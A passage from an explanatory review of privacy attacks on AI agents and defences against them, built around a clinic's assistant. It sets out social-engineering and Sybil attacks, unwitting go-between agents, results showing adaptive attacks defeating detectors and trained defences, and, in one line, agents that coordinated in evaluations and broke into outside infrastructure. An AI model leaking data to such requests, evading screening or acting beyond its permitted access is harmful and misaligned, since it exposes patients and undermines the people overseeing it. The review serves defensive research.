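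The two studies are compatible. Ogundoyin and Ikram looked at the data that reached each agent during routine work, and their main attacker only observed. Patil and colleagues gave an active attacker a correct plan and data that fitted together. Compositional leakage may therefore rarely happen by accident but be fairly easy to cause for someone who knows which tables to combine. The clinic has most reason to worry where several agents use the same patient number, because it makes their answers easy to match.

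### One hostile agent

Judging whether several attackers are worse than one requires knowing how much a single attacker can obtain. *CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2026) studies conversations between a user's assistant and an outside company's agent. The assistant had access to the user's emails, calendar, finances and medical history, and had to arrange travel, insurance or a home purchase. The outside agent could not change the assistant's model or instructions. It helped with the task but also asked for details it did not need, giving a plausible reason each time.

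The benchmark contains 611 of these privacy attacks across 12 fictional users. An attack succeeded if the assistant's messages to the outside agent contained the private detail the attacker sought. The table shows the results for travel planning. "Plan completed" is the average share of the plan's required parts that the assistant finished.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Plan completed |
|---|---|---|
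| GPT-5 | 88.5% | 96.6% |
| Grok 3 | 68.0% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8% | 95.2% |
| o3-mini | 53.4% | 75.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 32.5% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 83.1% |

The paper's summary gives a range of 37% to 88%, although the lowest rate in its travel results is 27.6%. The 37% seems to come from Gemini 2.5 Flash's average of 37.9% across all three kinds of task.

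The models that completed more of the plan generally leaked more, perhaps partly because a longer and more productive conversation gives the other side more chances to ask. Claude Haiku 3.5 leaked relatively little but left about a third of the plan unfinished. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the pattern is more informative than the exact rates.

Assistants had the most trouble with information that they should share only in outline. When buying a house, for example, an assistant may need to say that the user wants a guest room, but not whose parents visit, how often, or from where. In the insurance tasks, attacks on such information succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 in 94.1% of cases, compared with 83.2% for information related to the task but unnecessary and 57.7% for unrelated information. Such an assistant would have difficulty following the clinic's rule that the orthopaedic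 practice may learn about a patient's general health only in outline.

Gomaa and colleagues also instructed two models to consider whether each disclosure was necessary. With this instruction, the attacker's success rate fell from 67.2% to 43.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 27.6% to 16.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Four coordinated attackers against one

Several attackers might do better than one because they can share ideas and reinforce one another's requests. *SwarmLeak* (Farajidizaji, Raina and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 24 fictional group chats in healthcare, law, finance and software engineering. The victim agent could look up a record with five protected fields, such as a name, date of birth and medical record number, but its instructions prohibited posting any of them in the chat.

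In one condition, a single attacker posed as a colleague. In the other, four attackers posed as different colleagues and planned together in a private channel, while a fifth agent chose which of them spoke next. The researchers tried seven conversational strategies, such as creating time pressure or presenting disclosure as part of a routine handover. With 24 scenarios, seven strategies and two conditions, there were 336 runs per victim model.

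Each side had a budget of 200,000 tokens per run, and the group's private planning counted toward its total. The model GLM 5.2 controlled all the attackers. A run ended when the victim disclosed a field or the attackers used up their budget.

| Victim model | Any field leaked: one / four attackers | Average share of fields leaked: one / four | Victim looked up a protected field: one / four |
|---|---|---|---|
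| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 99.4% / 98.2% | 85.4% / 68.1% | 100% / 99.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.8% / 95.2% | 91.9% / 74.2% | 100% / 96.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 58.9% / 44.6% | 37.7% / 24.6% | 95.2% / 79.2% |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.6% / 0% | 0.1% / 0% | 64.3% / 46.4% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 9.5% / 10.1% |

Four attackers did no better than one against any of the five models. The largest difference in the share of runs with a leak was 14.3 percentage points, and in that case the single attacker did better. The choice of victim model mattered much more, with leak rates ranging from 0% to 99.4%. For the clinic, the model that runs its assistant therefore probably matters more than the number of people trying to deceive it.

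The group may have done worse because of the token budget. An attacker has to reread the conversation each time it writes, and the study counted those tokens. With four attackers, an agent that chose speakers, and a private discussion to follow, the group would have used up its budget quickly and probably had fewer chances to question the victim. The last column fits this explanation, since GPT-OSS looked up protected data less often when it faced the group. But the study did not test this, and a larger budget could change the result.

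The table also shows that an agent can look up private data without disclosing it. In 168 runs against a single attacker, GLM 5.2 retrieved protected fields in 64.3% of runs and disclosed a protected field in only one. However, in one conversation, Nemotron looked up the record and replied twice without revealing it, then included all five fields in its next reply.

As in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a low success rate per attempt gives limited protection, because an attacker who fails can try again. Farajidizaji and colleagues point out that even Muse Glimmer's record of no leaks in 336 runs is compatible with a true leak rate of about 1%.

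Agents can also coordinate without persuading anyone. In the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents found a shared channel during cybersecurity evaluations, exchanged information, delegated work, and then broke into outside infrastructure.

### Three false witnesses

A Microsoft test seems to contradict SwarmLeak's result. *Red-teaming a network of agents* (Microsoft Research, 2026) describes attacks on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, posted in forums, exchanged messages and traded goods. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, including versions of GPT-5, and had weeks of conversation history.

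In one attack, researchers registered three fake agents with official-sounding names. Each contacted the same victim about an invented audit and named the other two as contacts who could confirm it. An agent that tried to check the story therefore received confirmation from the attacker. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party uses false identities to look like several independent parties.

Many agents complied. One listed five of its own contacts on the platform, summarised its conversation with each, and gave times and message counts. Another added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions. Some agents refused, and one replied that "a chorus is not a credential". Microsoft Research does not report how many agents it tested this way or what share complied.

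#### Why both results can hold

SwarmLeak compares four attackers with one at equal cost. The Microsoft case shows that three false identities can succeed, but does not compare them with a single false auditor. One convincing message might have persuaded many of the same agents.

The attackers also had different options. In SwarmLeak, they could not invent emergencies or claim authority that their roles did not give them, so four colleagues could do little more than repeat a request that one had already made. In the Microsoft case, the additional identities provided false evidence to agents that were trying to be careful, which a lone attacker would have found harder to do. Coordination may therefore add little when attackers only apply more pressure, but more when the victim relies on other agents to check a claim.

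*When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025) provides suggestive evidence from simulated financial fraud, where malicious agents that interacted more in public usually defrauded more victims. The evidence is not conclusive because the study compared different models, and the more successful one may simply have been better at fraud. A direct test for privacy would send the invented audit to similar agents and vary whether one, two or three identities support it.

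Microsoft has also contrasted these failures with its earlier tests of a simulated marketplace, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to prompt injection. Microsoft says that even models like GPT-5 struggled in the larger network. A good result in one setting may therefore not carry over to another, but the models and attacks differed, so the contrast does not show that the network itself made agents weaker.

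#### Honest agents as go-betweens

An attacker can also use an honest agent without its owner's knowledge. In another case on the same platform, the attacker told one agent to welcome a second agent and report back on its setup. The first agent wrote its own friendly questions, which contained no trace of the attacker's message. Over five messages, the second agent disclosed its user's disability accommodation, medical schedule, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact, which the first agent passed on.

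Neither honest agent was colluding, because neither knew the attacker's purpose. Blocking messages from unknown senders would not have protected the second agent, because the questions it received came from an established member of the network. A malicious instruction can spread in a similar way. In another test, one passed through all six agents in a group and collected private data from each.

Microsoft Research recommends that platforms record which agent told what to whom, limit how far and how fast messages can spread, and check whether agents that support a claim are independent. It has not reported how well these measures work. The clinic could apply the last measure by confirming an audit through a contact it already has, rather than through anyone the supposed auditor names.

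### Disclosure by example

Attackers can also use false identities to influence agents without asking them for anything. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) simulated a social network for 2,533 agents, with no attacker involved. Each agent had a profile of a fictional person's health, finances, employment and other private matters. The agents wrote about 111,000 posts and replies over 25 simulated days.

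Agents' replies disclosed private information 12.8% of the time when the previous reply had done so, and 1.6% of the time when it had not. Priyanshu and colleagues call this social contagion, but some of the difference probably comes from the subject of the conversation. The leak rate was over 16% in a forum for introductions and under 2% in technical forums, so two leaks in a row may just mean that both agents were introducing themselves.

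The researchers then tested seven models one at a time on a fixed copy of the network. In some versions, they added posts in which invented agents casually shared details about their users, and gave those posts enough votes to make them prominent. They also compared agents with and without an explicit instruction not to share private information. The instruction reduced the number of leaking posts from 2,296 to 482 for GPT-5, but only from 2,624 to 2,102 for GPT-4o. These totals include runs with no planted posts, so they measure the effect of the instruction, not of the invented agents.

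A model judged whether each post revealed something from the profile. Priyanshu and colleagues treat their counts as an upper bound because some disclosures, such as giving one's name in an introduction, may be normal. An assistant that represents a patient on such a network would still need firmer limits than an instruction, because anyone could read its posts.

Examples can also make agents more careful. On Microsoft's platform, one agent's statement about privacy became a popular post, and other agents later repeated its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research gives no figures for this effect.

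## Training models to resist and screening what they read

Most of the attacks described so far succeed only if a model follows instructions in text that it should treat as information. Developers try to make this less likely by adding reminders to the prompt, training the model to ignore planted instructions, or having a second model screen what the agent reads. Each defence depends on a model to distinguish trusted from untrusted text, so it can lower the chance of a leak but not rule one out.

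### Marking outside text and repeating the request

The simplest defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks the parts of the context that come from a trusted source and tells the model to take its instructions from those parts. The clinic's software might put markers around every incoming email and tell the assistant that anything between them is correspondence. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, so that the assistant reads the receptionist's instruction last.

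Markers and reminders work only if the model follows them, and a model can still follow instructions in a marked email. Repeating the user's request leaves the planted instruction in place, so a model can carry out both. In several of the tests described earlier, agents leaked data and completed the user's task in the same run.

### Training the model

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source, using the role labels on its messages. The model learns from examples of conflicting instructions to follow the one from the higher-ranked role. If the clinic's assistant reads an email containing an instruction to forward a record, and the developer's instructions forbid this, the assistant should follow the developer.

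This learned ranking can fail even against attacks that were not adapted to it. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of GPT-4o-mini, which was trained this way. In those tests, existing attacks scored 0.68 and 0.75 on two benchmarks, where 1 means every attack succeeded.

Other methods train on attacks directly. StruQ, short for "structured queries", splits the input into one part for instructions and another for data, with reserved markers between them. It then trains the model on examples in which the data contains an instruction and the correct answer ignores it. SecAlign pairs two answers to the same poisoned input and trains the model to prefer the one that follows the user over the one that follows the planted text. Meta-SecAlign, a later version, is meant for agents as well as chatbots.

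Such training often fails to carry over to attacks unlike the training examples. In the tests that Narisetty and colleagues cite, attacks optimised against StruQ scored about 1.00 on one benchmark and 0.80 to 1.00 on the other. Those against SecAlign scored 0.88 and 0.46.

### Screening with a second model

A detector is a separate model that classifies outside text as safe or unsafe before the agent acts on it. If the detector flags an email, the software can withhold it from the agent. Many detectors are small classifiers trained on harmless text and known injections. An organisation can add a detector without changing its main model, so detectors are attractive to a clinic that buys its assistant from someone else.

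A detector can miss planted text that reads like ordinary business, as Microsoft's did in EchoLeak. A stricter detector produces more false alarms, and it would produce many in a clinic's inbox, because patients' emails are full of legitimate instructions. A detector that checks only the text cannot distinguish a patient who writes "Please send my results to my new doctor" from an impostor who writes the same thing to steal the results.

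Detectors can also look much better on standard tests than they are. Narisetty and colleagues report that a detector called Attention Tracker scored perfectly at separating attacks from harmless text on standard benchmarks. On another benchmark it missed 69% of attacks, and a trivial adjustment to the attacks raised the miss rate to 100%. They also note that a language model used as a detector is itself open to injection.

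Two other systems test how the text affects a model's behaviour. DataSentinel gives a model the incoming text along with a simple task that includes a secret key. If the model fails to repeat the key, DataSentinel flags the text as having changed the model's goal. MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with a request only to summarise what the tools returned. If the same tool call appears in both runs, MELON attributes it to planted text, since a summary should not have required it. Both systems miss planted text that influences the real task but doesn't affect the check.

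### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Researchers usually test such defences on collections of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed or adjusted using knowledge of the defence. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, broke defences including Google's Model Armor.

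The researchers used both automated methods, which improved each attempt using earlier results, and a public competition with over 500 participants. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. Against some detectors, the attacker also received feedback such as the detector's confidence score.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text | Above 95% |
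| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised warning to the prompt | 96–98% |
| StruQ | Trains on attacks | 100% of cases tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains on attacks | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains on attacks | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detectors | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| DataSentinel | Checks for a secret key | Above 80% |
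| MELON | Compares two runs | 76%; 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

The rows are not directly comparable because Nasr and colleagues largely kept each defence's original test. For StruQ, an attack succeeded if it made the model produce a fixed phrase. The DataSentinel figure is the model's accuracy on a task that the attacker had substituted for the user's. RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly address jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. In AgentDojo, attackers tried to make agents carry out harmful tool calls. This is closest to the clinic's situation, but no row measures the theft of private data separately.

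Nasr and colleagues tested whether a determined attacker could break each defence. They did not establish how much effort this would take in practice, so 95% is not the chance that the next malicious email to the clinic will succeed. They still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

#### Why fixed test sets mislead

On the AgentDojo benchmark, the standard fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. When attackers could adapt, they succeeded more than 95% of the time against all three defences.

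A fixed test set measures resistance to known attacks. Developers often use similar examples to build the defence, so it may learn little beyond the features of those examples. In most uses of machine learning, doing well on familiar cases is still useful because many future cases will be familiar. An attacker, however, looks for an unfamiliar case that works and can then use it repeatedly. Nasr and colleagues conclude that no experiment can prove a defence robust, and that the most a tester can do is try hard to break it and fail.

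It is less clear whether people or automated systems should carry out the test attacks. On a selected subset of their scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. OpenAI has since reported the reverse with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. On an internal copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for humans. The two studies used different targets and scenarios, but OpenAI's result suggests that human testing alone could now miss many weaknesses.

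Better automated attackers may help defenders too. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition, training on a fixed set of attacks failed against new ones. Training gave meaningful protection only when developers generated fresh attacks against the model as it learned, and it protected only against those kinds of attack. An automated attacker like GPT-Red could make this kind of training practical for prompt injection.

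### Results for models released in 2026

The July 2026 figures quoted by Schneier on Security come from the system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety test report Anthropic published with the model. The benchmark grew out of a successor to the Arena. It has 28 scenarios in coding, computer use and tool use, and 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked on several models. The attackers' goals include stealing private data, destroying data, compromising systems and making unintended payments.

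| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic tested the Claude models without extra safeguards but tested the others through their public services, which may include such safeguards. Any advantage from this difference would go to its competitors. The benchmark is a fixed set of attacks, so a low rate is open to the objection that Nasr and colleagues raised. Anthropic cites their paper in the same system card and warns that fixed sets can give "a false sense of security".

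OpenAI's own tests of indirect attacks ranked its models in the opposite order, with Luna the most resistant instead of the least. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in August, indirect attacks succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Attacks that GPT-Red generated and entered as user messages succeeded against Sol only about 0.05% of the time. Before relying on either ranking, a clinic choosing between the models would need to know which company's test better resembled its own inbox.

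Both companies have released newer models since then. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, but this description does not quantify the improvement. Anthropic followed Opus 5 with several models, including Claude Fable 5.2, which it announced in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The July rates may not hold for these newer models. Anthropic's other tests in the Opus 5 system card show that resistance can vary widely even among models of the same generation.

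#### The same models in different settings

The attackers in these other tests refined their methods by interacting with models. In the coding test, the attacker had practised on earlier models, while in the computer-use test it could practise on the test cases themselves. It made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios. The browser test used attacks by professional testers, with ten attempts in each of 129 environments.

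Each cell below gives the share of attempts that succeeded, first against the model alone and then with safeguards added. All the models used extended reasoning. In coding and computer use, the safeguards were probes, which inspect tool results and flag apparent injections before the model acts. In the browser, the safeguard was the product's "auto mode", which adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls.

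| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% / 2.09% | 7.14% / 5.11% | 31.5% / 0.08% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% / 0.09% | 2.25% / 1.46% | 0.93% / 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% / 0.41% | 0.82% / 0.46% | 29.7% / 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% / 0.18% | 0.54% / 0.25% | 3.70% / 0% |

Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by roughly a factor of ten in every setting. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 did slightly better than Opus 5 in coding and slightly worse in computer use, but was eight times as vulnerable in the browser. A model's good score in one setting is therefore weak evidence about how it will do in another.

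The browser column also shows how much the added screening can contribute. Nearly a third of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 alone, and none succeeded with auto mode. An attack has to get past both the input probes and the output classifier, so it can fail even when the model would have obeyed it. The low rate for the finished product is therefore weak evidence of how well the model itself resists.

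If the 129 environments were a random sample of the tasks that users give the agent, zero successes would still be consistent with up to about 2.3% of tasks being open to attack, at the 95% confidence level (1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 0.023). This bound applies only to attacks like those in the test, and a new method could succeed more often.

### The arithmetic of retries

An attacker who fails can usually send another email. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

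P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In the system card's benchmark, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in fifteen would be 1 − (1 − 0.031)¹⁵ ≈ 38%, but the reported rate was 20.0%. Reported rates for several other models also fall below this prediction. The Claude Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat and are for computer use without safeguards.

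| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.7% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |

The likely reason is that attempts always fail in some scenarios and succeed easily in others, where further attempts add little to the total. For example, suppose that Sol obeyed 14% of attempts in 22% of scenarios and never obeyed in the rest. One attempt would then succeed about 3.1% of the time (0.22 × 0.14), and 15 attempts about 20% of the time (0.22 × (1 − 0.86¹⁵)). Other mixtures would also fit these two figures, so the example shows only that differences between scenarios can explain the gap.

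In Anthropic's computer-use test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%), and all the successes occurred in one of the 14 scenarios. The attacker succeeded in about 7.5% of the 200 attempts in that scenario. At that rate, 15 independent attempts would have about a 69% chance of at least one success. In the other 13 scenarios, all 2,600 attempts failed.

An average can therefore overstate or understate the clinic's risk, because its assistant does much the same work every day rather than facing a random mixture of scenarios. If the assistant is especially vulnerable when sorting the morning's mail, the clinic's risk is far above the average, and every stranger who writes to it gets another attempt. If the assistant resists attacks well during that task, repeated attempts may gain an attacker very little. The clinic would have to test its own tasks repeatedly to find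 out which applies.

Real attackers also face limits that testers do not. Anthropic points out that attackers usually do not know the details of the system they are targeting, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. The second limit applies only if someone notices the failed attempts, so the clinic would need its software to record flagged emails and alert staff.

### How much to rely on the model

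Recent results have made some observers optimistic. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on the 129 browser scenarios with no successful attack. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) describes an encouraging test from outside the laboratories, in which an OpenClaw assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 received about 6,000 emailed attempts to make it reveal a secret. None worked. Willison, who has long warned about prompt injection, took this as a sign that developers' training makes such attacks much harder.

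Narisetty and colleagues accept that training and detectors can keep the success rates of many attacks low, but argue that neither can guarantee this while models cannot reliably separate instructions from data. They argue that if a defence's failures accumulate with repeated attempts, it reduces the number of incidents without limiting it. OpenAI also said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

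Bruce Schneier writes that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, though he agrees that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A commenter on his post objected that the paper cited for this claim is about jailbreaks, and that a future model might not mix trusted and untrusted text in a single stream. The objection is fair, since a weakness in today's designs doesn't prove that all possible designs share it, but it doesn't help anyone who has to deploy an agent now.

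Recent attack tests also suggest that the problem is not close to being solved. The security company PromptArmor reports in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks succeeded against leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The benchmark uses long business tasks, and its attackers' goals include data theft. PromptArmor sells assessments of such risks, so it has an interest in finding them, while developers have an interest in reporting low rates of successful attacks. Their results can differ and still both be accurate if the tests use different attacks and tasks.

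The evidence best supports using a well-trained model and a detector while assuming that both will sometimes fail. A failure rate of a fraction of a percent may be acceptable for a task such as drafting opening hours. But a leaked mental health note cannot be made private again, so the clinic would also want checks that work even when the model has followed the attacker's instructions.

#### What injection scores leave out

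Even a perfect injection score would not show that an agent protects privacy. The benchmark behind the 2.0% figure combines data theft, file destruction and unwanted payments in one score, and in earlier tests theft did not consistently rank above or below other harms. A model could improve its total by refusing payments without getting better at protecting records.

These scores also leave out leaks that involve no planted instruction, such as the orthopaedic clinic's overlong form or an entire patient file copied into a note for the front desk.

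If the 6,000 emails were independent and equally good attempts, the success rate would be below about 0.05% with 95% confidence. That bound may not apply to other kinds of private information, because the assistant's instructions specifically prohibited revealing the file that held the secret. The banking tests described earlier suggest that models leak such obvious secrets less often than other private details. The clinic could learn more about its own risk by putting invented patients in a test inbox, sending adaptive attacks alongside normal mail, and counting how often a diagnosis or an insurance number reaches someone who should not have it.

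## Enforcing data rules outside the model

A check must run outside the model to keep working after an attacker has fooled the clinic's assistant. The assistant can affect the outside world only through tool calls and what it tells its user. Before each tool call runs, ordinary code in the clinic's software can compare it with a set of rules and block it if it breaks one.

Security engineers call such a check a reference monitor. J. P. Anderson described the idea in a 1972 study for the US Air Force, and Narisetty and colleagues apply his three requirements to agents. Every call must pass through the monitor, which must be tamper-proof and small enough for people to verify. The model can propose any call but has no part in deciding whether it runs.

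A monitor that checked only the address on an email could stop the assistant from writing to strangers, but not from sending a mental health note to the insurer, which is a legitimate recipient of other information. To catch that mistake, the monitor needs a record of where the email's contents came from and who may read them.

### Labels for trust and for readers

Information-flow control provides this knowledge by labelling data and keeping the labels attached as the agent works. An integrity label records whether the data came from a trusted source, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. In the simplest scheme, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes, data is either trusted or untrusted, and either public or secret. The clinic needs finer distinctions, because its insurer and the orthopaedic clinic are allowed to read different data. *Securing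 AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes confidentiality labels that each list the permitted readers.

Let S(d) be the people permitted to read data d, and let R(c) be everyone who would receive something sent through channel c. The basic rule is:

Send d through c only if R(c) ⊆ S(d)

In other words, every recipient must be a permitted reader. When the agent combines two items, only people who may read both of them may read the result:

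S(d₁ combined with d₂) = S(d₁) ∩ S(d₂)

For integrity, a single untrusted source makes the combined item untrusted.

Suppose the clinic's assistant is writing to the orthopaedic clinic about the patient with knee pain, and the record carries these labels:

| Item | Permitted readers |
|---|---|
| Date of the visit | Patient, front desk, orthopaedic clinic, insurer |
| Reason for the visit | Patient, front desk, orthopaedic clinic |
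| Insurance number | Patient, front desk, insurer |

An email with the date and the reason may go to the orthopaedic clinic, which appears in both sets. If a receptionist copies in the insurer, the monitor blocks the email because the insurer may not read the reason. If the assistant writes a summary from all three items, only the patient and the front desk may read it, because only they may read all three. The summary cannot go to the orthopaedic clinic or the insurer, although each may read two of the three items. The monitor can enforce this without analysing the summary's wording.

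The readers rule limits where data can go, but a stranger's email could still cause the assistant to send the insurer a pointless message. Costa and colleagues therefore add an integrity rule that lets an agent take a consequential action only if trusted data led to it. Under the integrity rule alone, data could still go to the wrong reader, but only because of a trusted person's request. When both rules apply, an outgoing message needs a trusted origin and permitted recipients.

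Software cannot reliably tell which passages in the context influenced a given output, so the cautious approach is to give each output the combined labels of the entire context. After the assistant has read one email from a stranger, every later action counts as untrusted. When Costa and colleagues applied this approach to an ordinary GPT-4o agent, the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks it completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5%, even without an attack. Much of the later work tries to keep labels from spreading this far.

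### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. It builds on a design with two models that Willison proposed in 2023. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a clear account of its parts. If a receptionist asked the assistant to answer the orthopaedic clinic's latest email with the reason for the patient's visit, CaMeL would work as follows:

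1. **The planner.** A "privileged" model reads the receptionist's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of the language Python. The program finds the email, extracts the patient's name, looks up the reason for the visit and sends it to the orthopaedic clinic. The planner never sees the email.
2. **The quarantined reader.** A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the value the program needs, in this case a name.
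3. **The interpreter.** Ordinary software runs the program, makes the tool calls and records which earlier values each new value depends on.
4. **Capabilities.** The interpreter attaches to every value a record of its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, it runs a policy that examines these records and allows or denies the call.

Instructions planted in the email can reach only the quarantined reader, so they cannot add a step to the program. They can still corrupt the value the reader returns. If the reader returned another patient's name, the program would fetch the wrong record and try to send it. The policy would block this if the orthopaedic clinic was not allowed to read that record, but not if the other person was also a patient of the clinic.

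According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection covered by its threat model succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. The clinic might accept a drop of seven percentage points in task completion to protect patient records, but the extra tokens would nearly triple the cost of running the model.

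CaMeL applies its policies to one tool call at a time, so they are poorly suited to rules about a whole task, such as a requirement that the assistant log every disclosure before it finishes. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, converts the planner's program into a model of all its possible paths and checks such rules against that model before any tool runs. If it finds a violation, it sends the planner the offending path and prompts it for a new program. Its analysis of loops is conservative, so it may reject some safe programs.

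### Three other designs

FIDES, from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets one model keep planning step by step. When a tool result would add restrictions to the context's label, the software stores the restricted parts and shows the model a placeholder. The model can pass the placeholder to another tool without reading the stored contents. If the next step depends on those contents, the model can send a question to a quarantined model, whose answer must fit a fixed format. For example, the question could be whether an email requests an appointment, with only yes or no accepted. A one-word answer is too short to carry a planted instruction, so a policy can allow it to affect the plan.

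The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents running on GPT-4o completed when nobody attacked them.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

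Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same kind of checks, and 16 points more with o1, a stronger model. But FIDES on GPT-4o completed about 34 points fewer than an agent without checks.

FIDES stopped every attack in the AgentDojo test. The benchmark's scoring recorded three successful attacks, but the researchers judged that none was a real injection. The checks were essential, because 21 attacks succeeded when the researchers switched them off but still hid untrusted text. The labels were unusually favourable to FIDES. The researchers marked every type of field used in an AgentDojo attack as untrusted, so the test could not show what happens when a label is wrong.

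Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, take a simpler approach that requires no labels. A Progent policy is a list of rules about tool names and arguments, such as one that allows email only to the address in the patient's file. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside content, and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Software then checks each change with a solver, a program that can determine whether one set of logical conditions implies another. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if:

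A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any rule change that would allow a new call needs approval, which the clinic could leave to a person or a fixed setting. A planted instruction might fool the model that writes the rules, but it could not loosen them without that approval.

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. In this test, Shi and colleagues approved every change to the rules automatically, to represent a careless user. The rate was 2.5% with the first set of rules alone and zero with human review. Only 6% of changes needed approval, so a careful reviewer would have little to read.

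Progent does not track where a message's contents came from. If its rules allow an email to the insurer, that email can include the mental health note unless someone has written a rule that recognises the note's text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people find hard to write, and that planted text in a tool result may still lead to looser rules.

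*RTBAS* (2025) addresses the spread of labels by estimating which parts of the context matter for the next action, using a language model as a judge and a method based on the agent model's attention (its internal weighting of different parts of its input). It then removes the other parts and applies only the labels of the parts it keeps. Because the agent cannot use removed text, a wrong estimate should make it less useful without exposing the removed data. On AgentDojo, RTBAS blocked every attack that broke its policies and lowered task completion under attack by less than 2%. It also targets accidental leaks, which a defence against injection alone would miss.

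Narisetty and colleagues compare the four systems' coverage, which the last two columns summarise.

| System | What the check examines | What a model contributes | Protects actions | Protects confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Sources and readers of each argument | Writes the program | Yes | Yes |
| FIDES | Integrity and confidentiality labels | Chooses each step | Yes | Yes |
| Progent | Tool names and arguments | Writes and updates the rules | Yes | Partly |
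| RTBAS | Labels of the relevant context | Selects the relevant context | Yes | Yes |

The systems that protect confidentiality still need someone to specify who may read which data. AgentDojo provides no labels for this, and most of these results measure whether the agent obeyed an attacker rather than whether each fact reached only its permitted readers.

### An adaptive attack on Progent

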